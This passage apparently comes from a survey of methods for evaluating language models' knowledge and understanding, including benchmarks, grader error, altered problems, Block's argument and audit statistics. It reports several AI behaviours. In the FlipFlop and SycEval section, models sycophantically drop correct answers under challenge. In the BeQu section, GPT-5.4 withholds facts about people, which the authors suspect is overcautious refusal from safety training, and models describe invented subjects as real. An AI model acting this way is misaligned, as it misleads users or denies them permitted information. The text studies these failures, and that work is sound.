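The prompt requests facts in three parts, such as "Elizabeth I, place of death, Richmond". It suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for obscure ones. If the model doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list. Another language model, Gemma 4, then compares the list with the reference in both directions:

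precision = (model's statements that the reference supports) / (all the model's statements)

recall = (reference statements that the model's list supports) / (all reference statements)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the reference for Elizabeth I contained 20 facts, and five of the model's six claims each matched a different one, the precision would be 83%, the recall 25% and the F1 about 0.38.

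In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects. They graded 1,000 statements per model in each direction and ran the main test five times. The models did not include some of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results for seven of the 20:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 over five runs |
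|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% | 0.370 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 0.345 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 | 0.017 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 6.7% | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.7% | 5.6% | 0.086 | 0.004 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over the two Gemini models was not statistically significant. No model's recall exceeded 35%. Models with high precision tended to have low recall. GPT-5 Nano was the extreme case, as it made few statements but most of them were supported. The number of statements per subject was almost unrelated to F1.

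The scores varied little between runs, whether they were high or low. GPT-5.4's F1 was more than three times Llama 4 Scout's, yet both had a standard deviation of 0.010 over five runs, so the spread alone does not show which model was better. Each score is calculated over a thousand statements, so it can stay steady while individual answers change. For example, a model could list different facts about Elizabeth I each time and still get nearly the same score.

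A model with low recall may have learned the missing facts but not stated them. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, it returned an empty list for 15 subjects instead of 90. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people but for at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes GPT-5.4 less likely to describe people.

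Restricting GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations, such as date of birth, raised its precision to 77.3% but lowered its recall to 11.7%. BeQu therefore measures what a model states in response to a particular prompt, and a direct question might bring out more.

Giordano and Razniewski also invented 100 subjects, including the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, to see whether models would correctly return an empty list or describe things that don't exist.

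| Model | Invented subjects it described | Statements about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

Llama treated invented subjects as real most often, but DeepSeek wrote the most about each one it treated as real, with about 45 statements per subject compared with Llama's seven. Some of these statements are less serious than others. The prompt requires at least one statement of what kind of thing a named subject is, so some may say little more than that the Valdora Strait is a strait. An invented subject could also become real, such as the iPhone 19 Pro, which is on the list.

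### Incomplete references

A claim that the reference doesn't support may still be true. Across all 20 models in BeQu, the grader found that the reference contradicted 7.0% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 43.8%. Most of the statements that lowered precision were therefore unconfirmed rather than shown to be false. For GPT-5.4, the grader found 4.7% contradicted and 28.2% unconfirmed. If half of the unconfirmed statements were true, the model's accuracy would be about 81% instead of 67%.

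Some of these cases arise because the grader receives only the ten passages that a search program ranks as most relevant. One model's answer included the statement that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, an area of Kolkata. The statement earned no credit because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

The collection of documents was also far from complete. In a check on 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski found that 20 web documents held 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200. A larger reference would probably raise precision, because it would support more of the models' true statements, and lower recall, because the models would have more facts to cover. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their absolute scores because all of them were checked against the same reference.

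### Errors by the grader

Giordano and Razniewski compared Gemma 4's verdicts with human verdicts on 200 statements and found 83% agreement. The sample is small, and the human judges may also have made mistakes, but an error rate near 17% would distort the scores considerably.

Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a fraction *e* of answers, whether they are right or wrong. A model with a true accuracy of *t* will then appear to have an accuracy of

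*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*

If *e* is 0.17, a model that is right 60% of the time will score about 57%, and one that is right 20% of the time will score about 30%. The real difference of 40 points shrinks to about 26. Repeating the test won't correct this, because the average over many runs approaches the distorted score.

Random errors of this kind do not change the models' ranking, but errors that favour a certain style of answer can. BeQu's grader, for example, was sometimes too strict about wording. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but got no credit for the reference statement that it is a branch line. A model with the same knowledge would have scored higher if it had used the reference's terms.

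### Leaked answers

When researchers publish a test, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorized the answer key will repeat the key's errors, so its answers depend on the key rather than on the facts.

One safeguard is to keep some questions private. When it launched its new version, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, with the private questions slightly easier if anything. Widespread memorizing of the public questions should have raised the public scores, so this is good evidence against it. The comparison can't rule out that both sets leaked, or that a particular model memorized some answers. Follow-up questions and altered problems can help reveal either problem.

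### Questions without a settled answer

Some open-ended questions have no single right answer. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that call for particular facts, such as the heights of the five tallest mountains, from those that leave more freedom, such as a request for a joke. For factual questions, it extracts the key points from a reference answer and checks whether the model's answer contains each one. For the others, a language model writes sample answers at five levels of quality and uses them as a guide to rank the real answers.

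Fan and colleagues compared their method's rankings with human rankings on two sets of questions in Chinese, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order. Their method scored 0.45 and 0.56, while ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, scored 0.13 and 0.05. Counting words shared with a reference answer is therefore a poor way to grade long answers. But agreement with human rankings is evidence of truth only to the extent that the people checked the facts, and some answers, such as jokes, may not contain any facts to check.

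Even a question of interpretation can involve facts. One of Fan and colleagues' examples asks about the themes and symbolism of Edgar Allan Poe's "short story" *The Raven*. *The Raven* is a poem, and a grader can check whether the model points this out, even though readers may disagree about what the raven stands for.

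## Probing for understanding with explanations, applications and altered problems

A model can answer an open-ended question correctly without being able to explain or use the answer. For example, it might state that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, as thousands of textbooks do, but be unable to work out what would happen if the tilt changed. To check for this, a tester can ask the model to explain the fact, apply it, draw consequences from it and answer questions in which the conditions have changed.

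### What understanding adds to a right answer

A pupil whose teacher tells her that the tilt causes the seasons may know why there are seasons without understanding it. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2015), described the difference as a set of abilities. Someone who understands that *p* is true because of *q* can:

- follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
- explain it in her own words;
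- infer *p* from *q*;
- infer a similar conclusion from a similar reason;
- supply the right reason when given *p* or a similar conclusion.

The fourth ability separates understanding from memory most clearly because it requires an answer that nobody has already given. The table shows four kinds of question about one concept.

| What the question asks for | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
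| Explanation | Why is London warmer in June than in December? | The northern half of the Earth leans toward the Sun in June, so the Sun climbs higher and the days are longer |
| Application | A planet has a circular orbit and an axis tilted by 25°. What season is it in the south when it is summer in the north? | Winter |
| Consequence | If distance from the Sun caused the seasons, when would Sydney have its summer? | At the same time as London |
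| Changed condition | If the Earth's axis were tilted by 40° instead of 23.4°, would London ever have 24 hours of daylight? | Yes, around midsummer |

The explanation is the easiest of these to recite, while the last answer requires a calculation. The polar circle, beyond which the Sun stays up all day at midsummer, lies at 90° minus the tilt. A tilt of 40° would move it from 66.6° to 50° north, so London, at 51.5°, would have a midsummer day when the Sun never set.

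A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. One that has memorized the standard explanation might still deny that London would have a midnight sun under the changed condition. Another might answer that question correctly by applying the formula but be unable to explain why the formula holds.

Some definitions of understanding refer only to answers. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats a domain as a set of questions and defines understanding the domain as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. Most domains contain too many questions to ask them all, so the tester has to take a sample. If a model correctly answers all of 300 questions drawn at random, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on the whole set is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the set that was sampled, so a test drawn from textbook questions about the seasons doesn't limit the error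 rate on questions about planets with unusual tilts.

The same paper argues that an explanation can show more than a bare answer, because it effectively answers many similar questions that the tester didn't ask. The rule about the polar circle, for example, covers every tilt and every city. But this assumes a model that states the rule will also use it.

### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people depend on a similar assumption, that someone who answers a few good questions correctly would also answer many others correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is justified for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question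 will expose the mistake.

They put the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F<sub>h</sub>* the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F<sub>h</sub>* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

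A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must understand the concept. Suppose people only ever think that a haiku's lines have either 5, 7 and 5 syllables or 5, 8 and 5. Asking for the syllable counts is then a keystone. A model might answer "5, 7, 5" and then accept a poem with lines of 5, 6 and 5 syllables. Its interpretation would lie outside *F<sub>h</sub>*, so the keystone would not detect the misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

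They conclude that human tests are valid for models if models can misinterpret concepts only in the ways people do. This condition is stronger than necessary, because a test would still be valid if a model made errors that no person makes, as long as those errors led to wrong answers on the keystone. The definition is also strict, since it counts even one wrong label as a failure to understand the concept, and people make slips too.

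To look for such failures, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They graded the 224 definitions themselves. They then gave the models three tasks:

- classify: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept;
- generate: write an example that meets stated constraints;
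- edit: change an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept.

For the classification task, the researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

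The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often some of them then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classify, as published | Classify, plain error rate | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | about 33% | 62% | 52% |
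| All seven models | 0.55 | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice the plain error rates. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 mean no better than guessing. The 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, though it is easy to misread as more than half.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. A person who had misunderstood the scheme would not have noticed the mistake.

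Such cases suggest that a model may have no single interpretation of a concept. To test this, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt which of the two it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in about 2%.

Another procedure started from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. To catch a model that approves everything, the researchers also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the procedure would miss cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and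 then approves it.

In one of their examples, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, one on the father's side and the other on the mother's. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. The disagreement shows that Claude made a mistake, but the mistake was in the grading.

A model can be consistent about examples it has just produced and still be unreliable on related questions. On the first of these tests, o3-mini almost always recognized its own examples, but on the second its grades were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

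### Replies to the Potemkin study

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the premise about people. Students do memorize definitions and standard problems, and some pass exams without being able to apply what they learned. The post also criticizes the doubled rates, the use of Reddit posts and the lack of human test-takers for comparison. But in correcting for the doubling, it wrongly halves the rates for generating and editing too, which the researchers had not doubled.

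The missing human comparison is the most serious of these objections. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of model failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But selected, striking examples don't show how often people fail. If people who could define a concept also misclassified a quarter of the examples, the classification results would not distinguish models from people. The post's writer doubts that people would do that badly and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly.

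The study also can't show how much more likely a model is to use a concept correctly when it has defined it correctly. The models gave only about 13 wrong definitions, too few to compare their performance on those concepts with the rest. Correct definitions might still go with correct use more often than wrong ones do, without guaranteeing it.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested a larger keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten further questions correctly, and found that the larger keystone helped only modestly. But this standard is demanding, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

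The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Its method is more lasting. To find out whether a model can use a concept, a tester has to ask the model to use it, because even a good definition doesn't show that it can.

### Problems altered to make the remembered answer wrong

A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat has room for the farmer and one of them, and he can't leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat with the cabbage. The well-known answer is seven crossings. If the tester changes the puzzle so that the boat has room for the farmer and all three, the answer is one. A model that still answers seven has probably matched the puzzle to a familiar text without accounting for the change.

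Altered problems indirectly test Nozick's first condition. The test is imperfect because the tester changes the prompt, not the world. A model could correctly answer a question about an Earth tilted at 40° and still have the real tilt stored as 30°. Its success on the altered question shows that its answer depends on the stated condition, but not that its stored information about the actual world is right.

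Altering a test can show how a model got its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe an early example in which a model reads an argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. One argument holds that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Google's BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

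BERT dates from 2018, and later models do far better on tasks of this kind. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection in two ways, one that left the original solution method usable and one that made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini was about 16 percentage points less accurate on problems altered in the second way. Some models applied a learned method without checking whether it still worked.

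A model can even fail on an alteration it made itself, as Mancoridis and Hitzig found with their "none of the above" test. They tested models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and the problem was not limited to the older ones.

A lower score on altered problems doesn't prove that a model had memorized the originals, because the altered versions may be harder. To allow for this, a tester can include changes that shouldn't affect difficulty, such as new numbers in the same equation, and can count how often the model gives the original answer. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 74 of the altered ones. If 18 of its 26 errors on the altered problems repeat the original answer, memorization is a likely cause. If only one does, the altered problems were probably harder for the model.

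The model may also treat the change as the user's mistake. If a prompt describes a boat that holds everything, a model might answer the usual version of the puzzle instead, as a person might. The tester can reduce this risk by pointing out that the problem differs from the usual one, but that makes the test easier, so it is best to run the test with and without the warning and report both scores.

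Altered problems can leak into training data like any other test questions. A program that produces new alterations for each test helps, as long as it can also calculate the new answers. This is simple for arithmetic or the latitude of the polar circle, but much harder for history. If Elizabeth I had died in 1601, historians could disagree about who would have succeeded her, so the tester would have no reference answer.

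### Cross-examination and adaptive interviews

In a cross-examination, the tester asks questions whose answers should fit together and looks for contradictions. Suppose a model answers that London would have a midnight sun if Earth's tilt were 40°. The tester then asks where the tropics would lie, which are the furthest places from the equator where the Sun can be directly overhead. The right answer is 40° north and south. Next, the tester asks whether the Sun would ever be overhead in Cairo, at 30° north. If the model gives 40° for the tropics but answers no for Cairo, its answers contradict each other.

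The success of a cross-examination depends on the examiner. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user told it "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. It often fooled people in short conversations, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. But people who set out to explore what the program could do were rarely fooled for long.

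In an interview, the tester adapts each question to the last answer. The tester might begin with a question of medium difficulty, then ask a harder one after a right answer or an easier one after a wrong answer. If there are 32 levels of difficulty and the model never makes a careless mistake or a lucky guess, five questions are enough to find the highest level it can handle, because each answer rules out half of the remaining levels. In practice, the tester needs several questions at each level, since one answer may be due to chance.

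In an interview, two models may receive different questions, so their scores are harder to compare. The interviewer can also give away the answer. "Are you sure the Sun is never overhead in Cairo?" suggests a correction, and a model that changes its answer may have picked up the hint without working anything out. Writing the rules for follow-up questions in advance reduces both problems but makes the interview less flexible.

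### When a model gives up a right answer

Models often abandon right answers when a user challenges them. In the *FlipFlop* experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks and then questioned their answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and every model was less accurate after the challenge. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour in newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on mathematics and medical questions. After a rebuttal, the models' answers went from right to wrong in about 15% of cases and from wrong to right in about 44%.

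Training can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, because people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. A changed answer may therefore reflect sycophancy rather than a lack of knowledge. An improved answer may also reflect sycophancy, since a model that accepts every rebuttal will also accept a correct one.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When asked "Are you sure?", it changes 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which is 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If half of the 12 become right, its accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. Wrong answers are twice as likely to change as right ones, so a change is some evidence that the original answer was wrong. But two-thirds of the changed answers were originally right, so a tester who treated every change as a sign of ignorance would usually be mistaken.

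The tester can separate compliance from ignorance by asking the original question several more times in new conversations, without a challenge. If the model gives its first answer in 19 of 20 samples, it probably changed that answer because of the challenge. If its answers vary widely, it was probably uncertain from the start. The tester should also challenge right and wrong answers in the same words and with the same confidence. If the model changes only its wrong answers, it is responding to something other than the challenge.

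Keeping an answer when challenged doesn't prove knowledge, because a developer could train a model to defend every answer, right or wrong. A better challenge gives a reason, such as a calculation with a deliberate mistake. A model that understands the subject should be able to find and explain the mistake, and should change its answer when the reason is sound.

### Block's machine and the limits of behavioural tests

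Tests that use explanations, altered problems or interviews all consist of questions and answers. Block argued that no such test, however well designed, can prove that a system is intelligent. He was criticizing the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, a definition derived from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation.

Block imagined a machine that has this capacity for an hour. A person can type only a limited amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine then works as follows:

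1. The judge types a remark, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second line, B.
3. The judge replies with C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth line of one of them.

It continues like this until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, and plays brilliantly only because he copies each one's moves against the other.

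The methods described so far would not expose this machine, because its recordings include good answers to altered problems, cross-examinations and every adaptive interview that fits into an hour. An ordinary memorizer fails when the question changes, but Block's machine has a stored reply to the changed question too. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His argument excludes only certain kinds of process, so Martians with minds quite different from ours could still be intelligent.

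Most replies from defenders of behavioural tests concern the size of the list. Suppose that the judge makes 50 remarks in the hour and chooses each from only ten possibilities. There are 10<sup>50</sup> paths through the conversation, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, and a real judge could choose from far more than ten remarks at each turn. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot concluded that Block's machine is a problem only if Turing meant to define thinking. If he meant only that any machine that passes the test in the actual world thinks, an impossible machine is no counterexample. Shieber (2006) similarly argues that the test can still provide statistical proof, though not logical proof, on weak assumptions about what machines could actually exist.

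McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes the Copeland and Proudfoot reply and a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to require a program to be of reasonable size as well as pass the test. A small program can't store every conversation, so one that passes must have compressed information about the world into a more general form.

McDermott challenges the claim that the machine is obviously unintelligent. Suppose that scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, and that an automatic procedure worked out all its replies in advance and put them in a table. The table would be an "optimized" version of the program, and nobody would have had to think up the replies. If the original program had mental states, McDermott argues, we can't assume that the table has none. He acknowledges that few people share this view of the table.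 The argument also depends on such a program being possible.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection to Block's argument. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

McDermott also points out that the machine needs a fixed time limit and judges who can't compare notes. If the table holds one reply for each point in a conversation, two judges who make the same remarks will get identical replies. Asking the same questions in separate conversations might therefore reveal such a machine, although Block's first version would be harder to catch because it picks among recorded conversations at random.

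Block's argument succeeds against the definition because the machine only has to be possible in principle. It has much less force against a tester who examines a real language model, which can't contain replies to all possible questions. If such a model answers thousands of newly altered problems, it must have some way of generalizing. The size argument doesn't show that the model generalizes in the right way, because a system can combine a great deal of memory with many rough shortcuts without needing an impossibly large table.

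### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers disagreed about whether language models understand anything long before the current models appeared. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% said yes and 49% said no. One side pointed to the models' performance on tests. The other argued that a system that has only processed text has learned the form of language without its meaning, so it can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt a tickle.

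Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which they regard as compact mental models that include causes. Their example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. A language model might instead reach similar answers through a huge number of statistical correlations. Tests designed for people assume the human method, so a high score may not mean the same for a model. But Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether such correlations could amount to a different kind of understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that whether a model understands depends on the account of understanding used. If a model has no satisfactory internal representations and world models, it may lack understanding on accounts that require them.

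Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should look for those representations directly. They take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and distinguish three levels:

- conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing;
- state-of-the-world understanding connects things to one another as facts;
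- principled understanding connects many facts through one rule.

Their example of the first level comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when a text or picture was about the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they increased the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model wrote, rather than just appearing alongside the topic.

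A small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello illustrates the second level. It was never given a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. To rule out memorization, researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games. Probes of its hidden states could identify the contents of each square, with error rates as low as 1.7%. Changing the internal representation of a square also changed the model's predictions.

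The third level has the most detailed evidence. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer model to add numbers "modulo 113", which means starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The model first memorized its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat the numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle, which gives the right remainder. They switched off parts of the model to measure separately how well the memorized examples and the new method worked.

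A high score on new sums suggests that a model uses a general method, but only examining the model's internals showed which method it was. However, the addition and Othello models are small systems with exact rules, and a model that can track 64 squares might not be able to track a hospital ward or a legal dispute.

Larger models seem to use many methods at once. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude estimates the sum while separately working out its last digit, then combines the results. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorized text and rough shortcuts to general rules. They argue that even broad success on tests cannot show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shallow shortcuts.

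This objection to inferring a mechanism from a score is sound, but well-chosen questions can still rule out some mechanisms. BERT's shortcut failed when researchers changed the words it depended on. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can write questions on which the shortcut and the principle give different answers. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to test for, but examining the model may reveal them.

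Internal evidence has a similar gap, because a model can contain a sound mechanism without using it. The Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules were enough. Researchers have found a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one task, for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Other mechanisms can override it when the content is implausible, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that apples are institutions than one of the same form concluding that apples are fruits. To show that the logical circuit produced a particular answer, researchers would have to switch it off and see whether the answer changed.

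## Using both methods in one evaluation

Measuring agreement takes less work than checking answers against references, so a tester can group the answers by agreement and then check some from every group, including the one where the samples agree.

### An audit of two groups

The tester first fixes the number of samples per question, the temperature and the rule for agreement. For example, the rule might be that all five samples must have the same meaning. The audit then has five steps:

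1. Sample the answers to each question and take the most common one as the model's answer.
2. Put each answer in the agreed group or the disagreed group.
3. Draw a random sample from each group and have people check it against references, without telling them which group an answer came from.
4. Estimate the number of errors in each group.
5. Decide which uses of agreement the results justify.

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the tester needs about

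*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

checks. The tester has to guess *p* in advance. For a guess of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or 385 after rounding up. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The size of the group makes little difference unless the tester checks a large part of it.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and its samples agree on 9,000 of them. The tester checks the answers to 385 questions where the samples agree and 215 where they disagree.

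| | Agreed | Disagreed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers checked | 385 | 215 | 600 |
| Wrong among those checked | 23 | 70 | 93 |
| Estimated error rate | 6.0% | 32.6% | 8.6% |
| 95% interval | 3.7% to 8.3% | 27.0% to 38.1% | 6.5% to 10.8% |
| Estimated errors | about 540 | about 325 | about 865 |

An answer in the disagreed group is more than five times as likely to be wrong as one in the agreed group. But the agreed group is nine times as large, so it contains about 62% of the errors. Given sampling error, that share could be roughly 52% to 72%.

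To get the overall rate, the tester has to weight each group by its size. Dividing 93 by 600 would give 15.5%, nearly twice the correct estimate, because the tester checked a much larger share of the answers that disagreed.

The weighted estimate is sound even if a poor signal defines the groups. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated such audits on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence instead of by agreement, but the mathematics is the same. The models' stated confidence was often badly calibrated, but the accuracy estimates had almost no bias. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

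In the example, dividing the answers into groups barely improves the overall estimate. Checking 600 answers drawn at random from all 10,000 would also give the overall error rate to within about 2.2 points. But only about 60 of them would be disagreed answers, so the tester would know that group's error rate only to within about 12 points.

Using another model to check answers may not save human work, because people must first measure how often that model makes mistakes. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers without an answer key, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model being judged. In just six pairs, correcting for the judge's mistakes would take fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. On a second test, with questions about images, this was true of no pair. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting for its mistakes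 would take about four times as many human labels as direct checking.

### A published audit and its costs

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind at Amazon. The audit covered 12,726 artificial product descriptions, each with a label for whether the text supports a particular claim about the product. If a description gives a laptop stand a "Silver Finish" but no weight, the label is "correct" for the colour silver, "incorrect" for black and "unknown" for a weight of 1.2 kg. For each product, the researchers compared the original label with the majority of 21 votes, which came from seven models given three different prompts each rather than from repeated samples of one model.

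| | Vote matched the label | Vote contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11,310 | 1,416 |
| Labels an expert checked | 400 | 1,416 |
| Estimated share of original labels that were wrong | 2.4% | 66.8% |
| Estimated errors | about 270 | 946 |

The expert rejected 12 of the 400 sampled matching labels, or 3.0%. The table's estimate is lower because the expert found no errors among the labels with unanimous votes, which made up 41% of all matching labels but only a quarter of the sample.

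The original labels looked 92.6% accurate when counting only the errors in the contradicted group. The audit of the matching group lowered this estimate to 90.5%. After the expert corrected the contradicted labels, the estimated accuracy was 97.9%, with a 95% interval from 96.7% to 99.0%.

The 267,246 model calls cost $290.50, or about two cents per product. The expert made 1,816 judgments, covering 14% of the labels. If each judgment cost one dollar, a price chosen only for illustration, the expert's work would have cost about six times as much as the model calls, and checking all the labels by hand would have cost $12,726.

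Only about 22% of the errors were in the matching group, compared with 60% in Zhang and colleagues' financial questions. One likely reason is that the panel did not share most of the mistakes in the original labels, whereas a model often repeats its own mistakes. The panel members still shared many errors with one another, and Scarinci and colleagues estimate that their 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

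The human checks also have weaknesses. The first expert, who rejected 12 of the 400 labels, could see the panel's vote, which may have encouraged agreement with it. A second expert, who could not see the vote, reportedly rejected five labels and disagreed with the first on only five. These figures cannot all be right, because the two experts must have disagreed on at least seven labels. The error rate in the matching group is probably low, but it is less certain than the published interval suggests.

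### When the checks find no errors

A sample with no errors can still come from a group that contains many. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The unanimous votes at Amazon had no errors in 100 checks, which puts the upper limit on their error rate at 3%, or about 140 of some 4,600 labels. But the published interval is calculated as if that rate were exactly zero.

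A second audit is closer to repeated sampling. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026; not the Ding who analysed the graduate students' samples) examined 1,507 tasks that test whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws. They had one model label every task twice with the same prompt, looking for inconsistent materials, such as a description and a crash report that concern different flaws. The two labels matched on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

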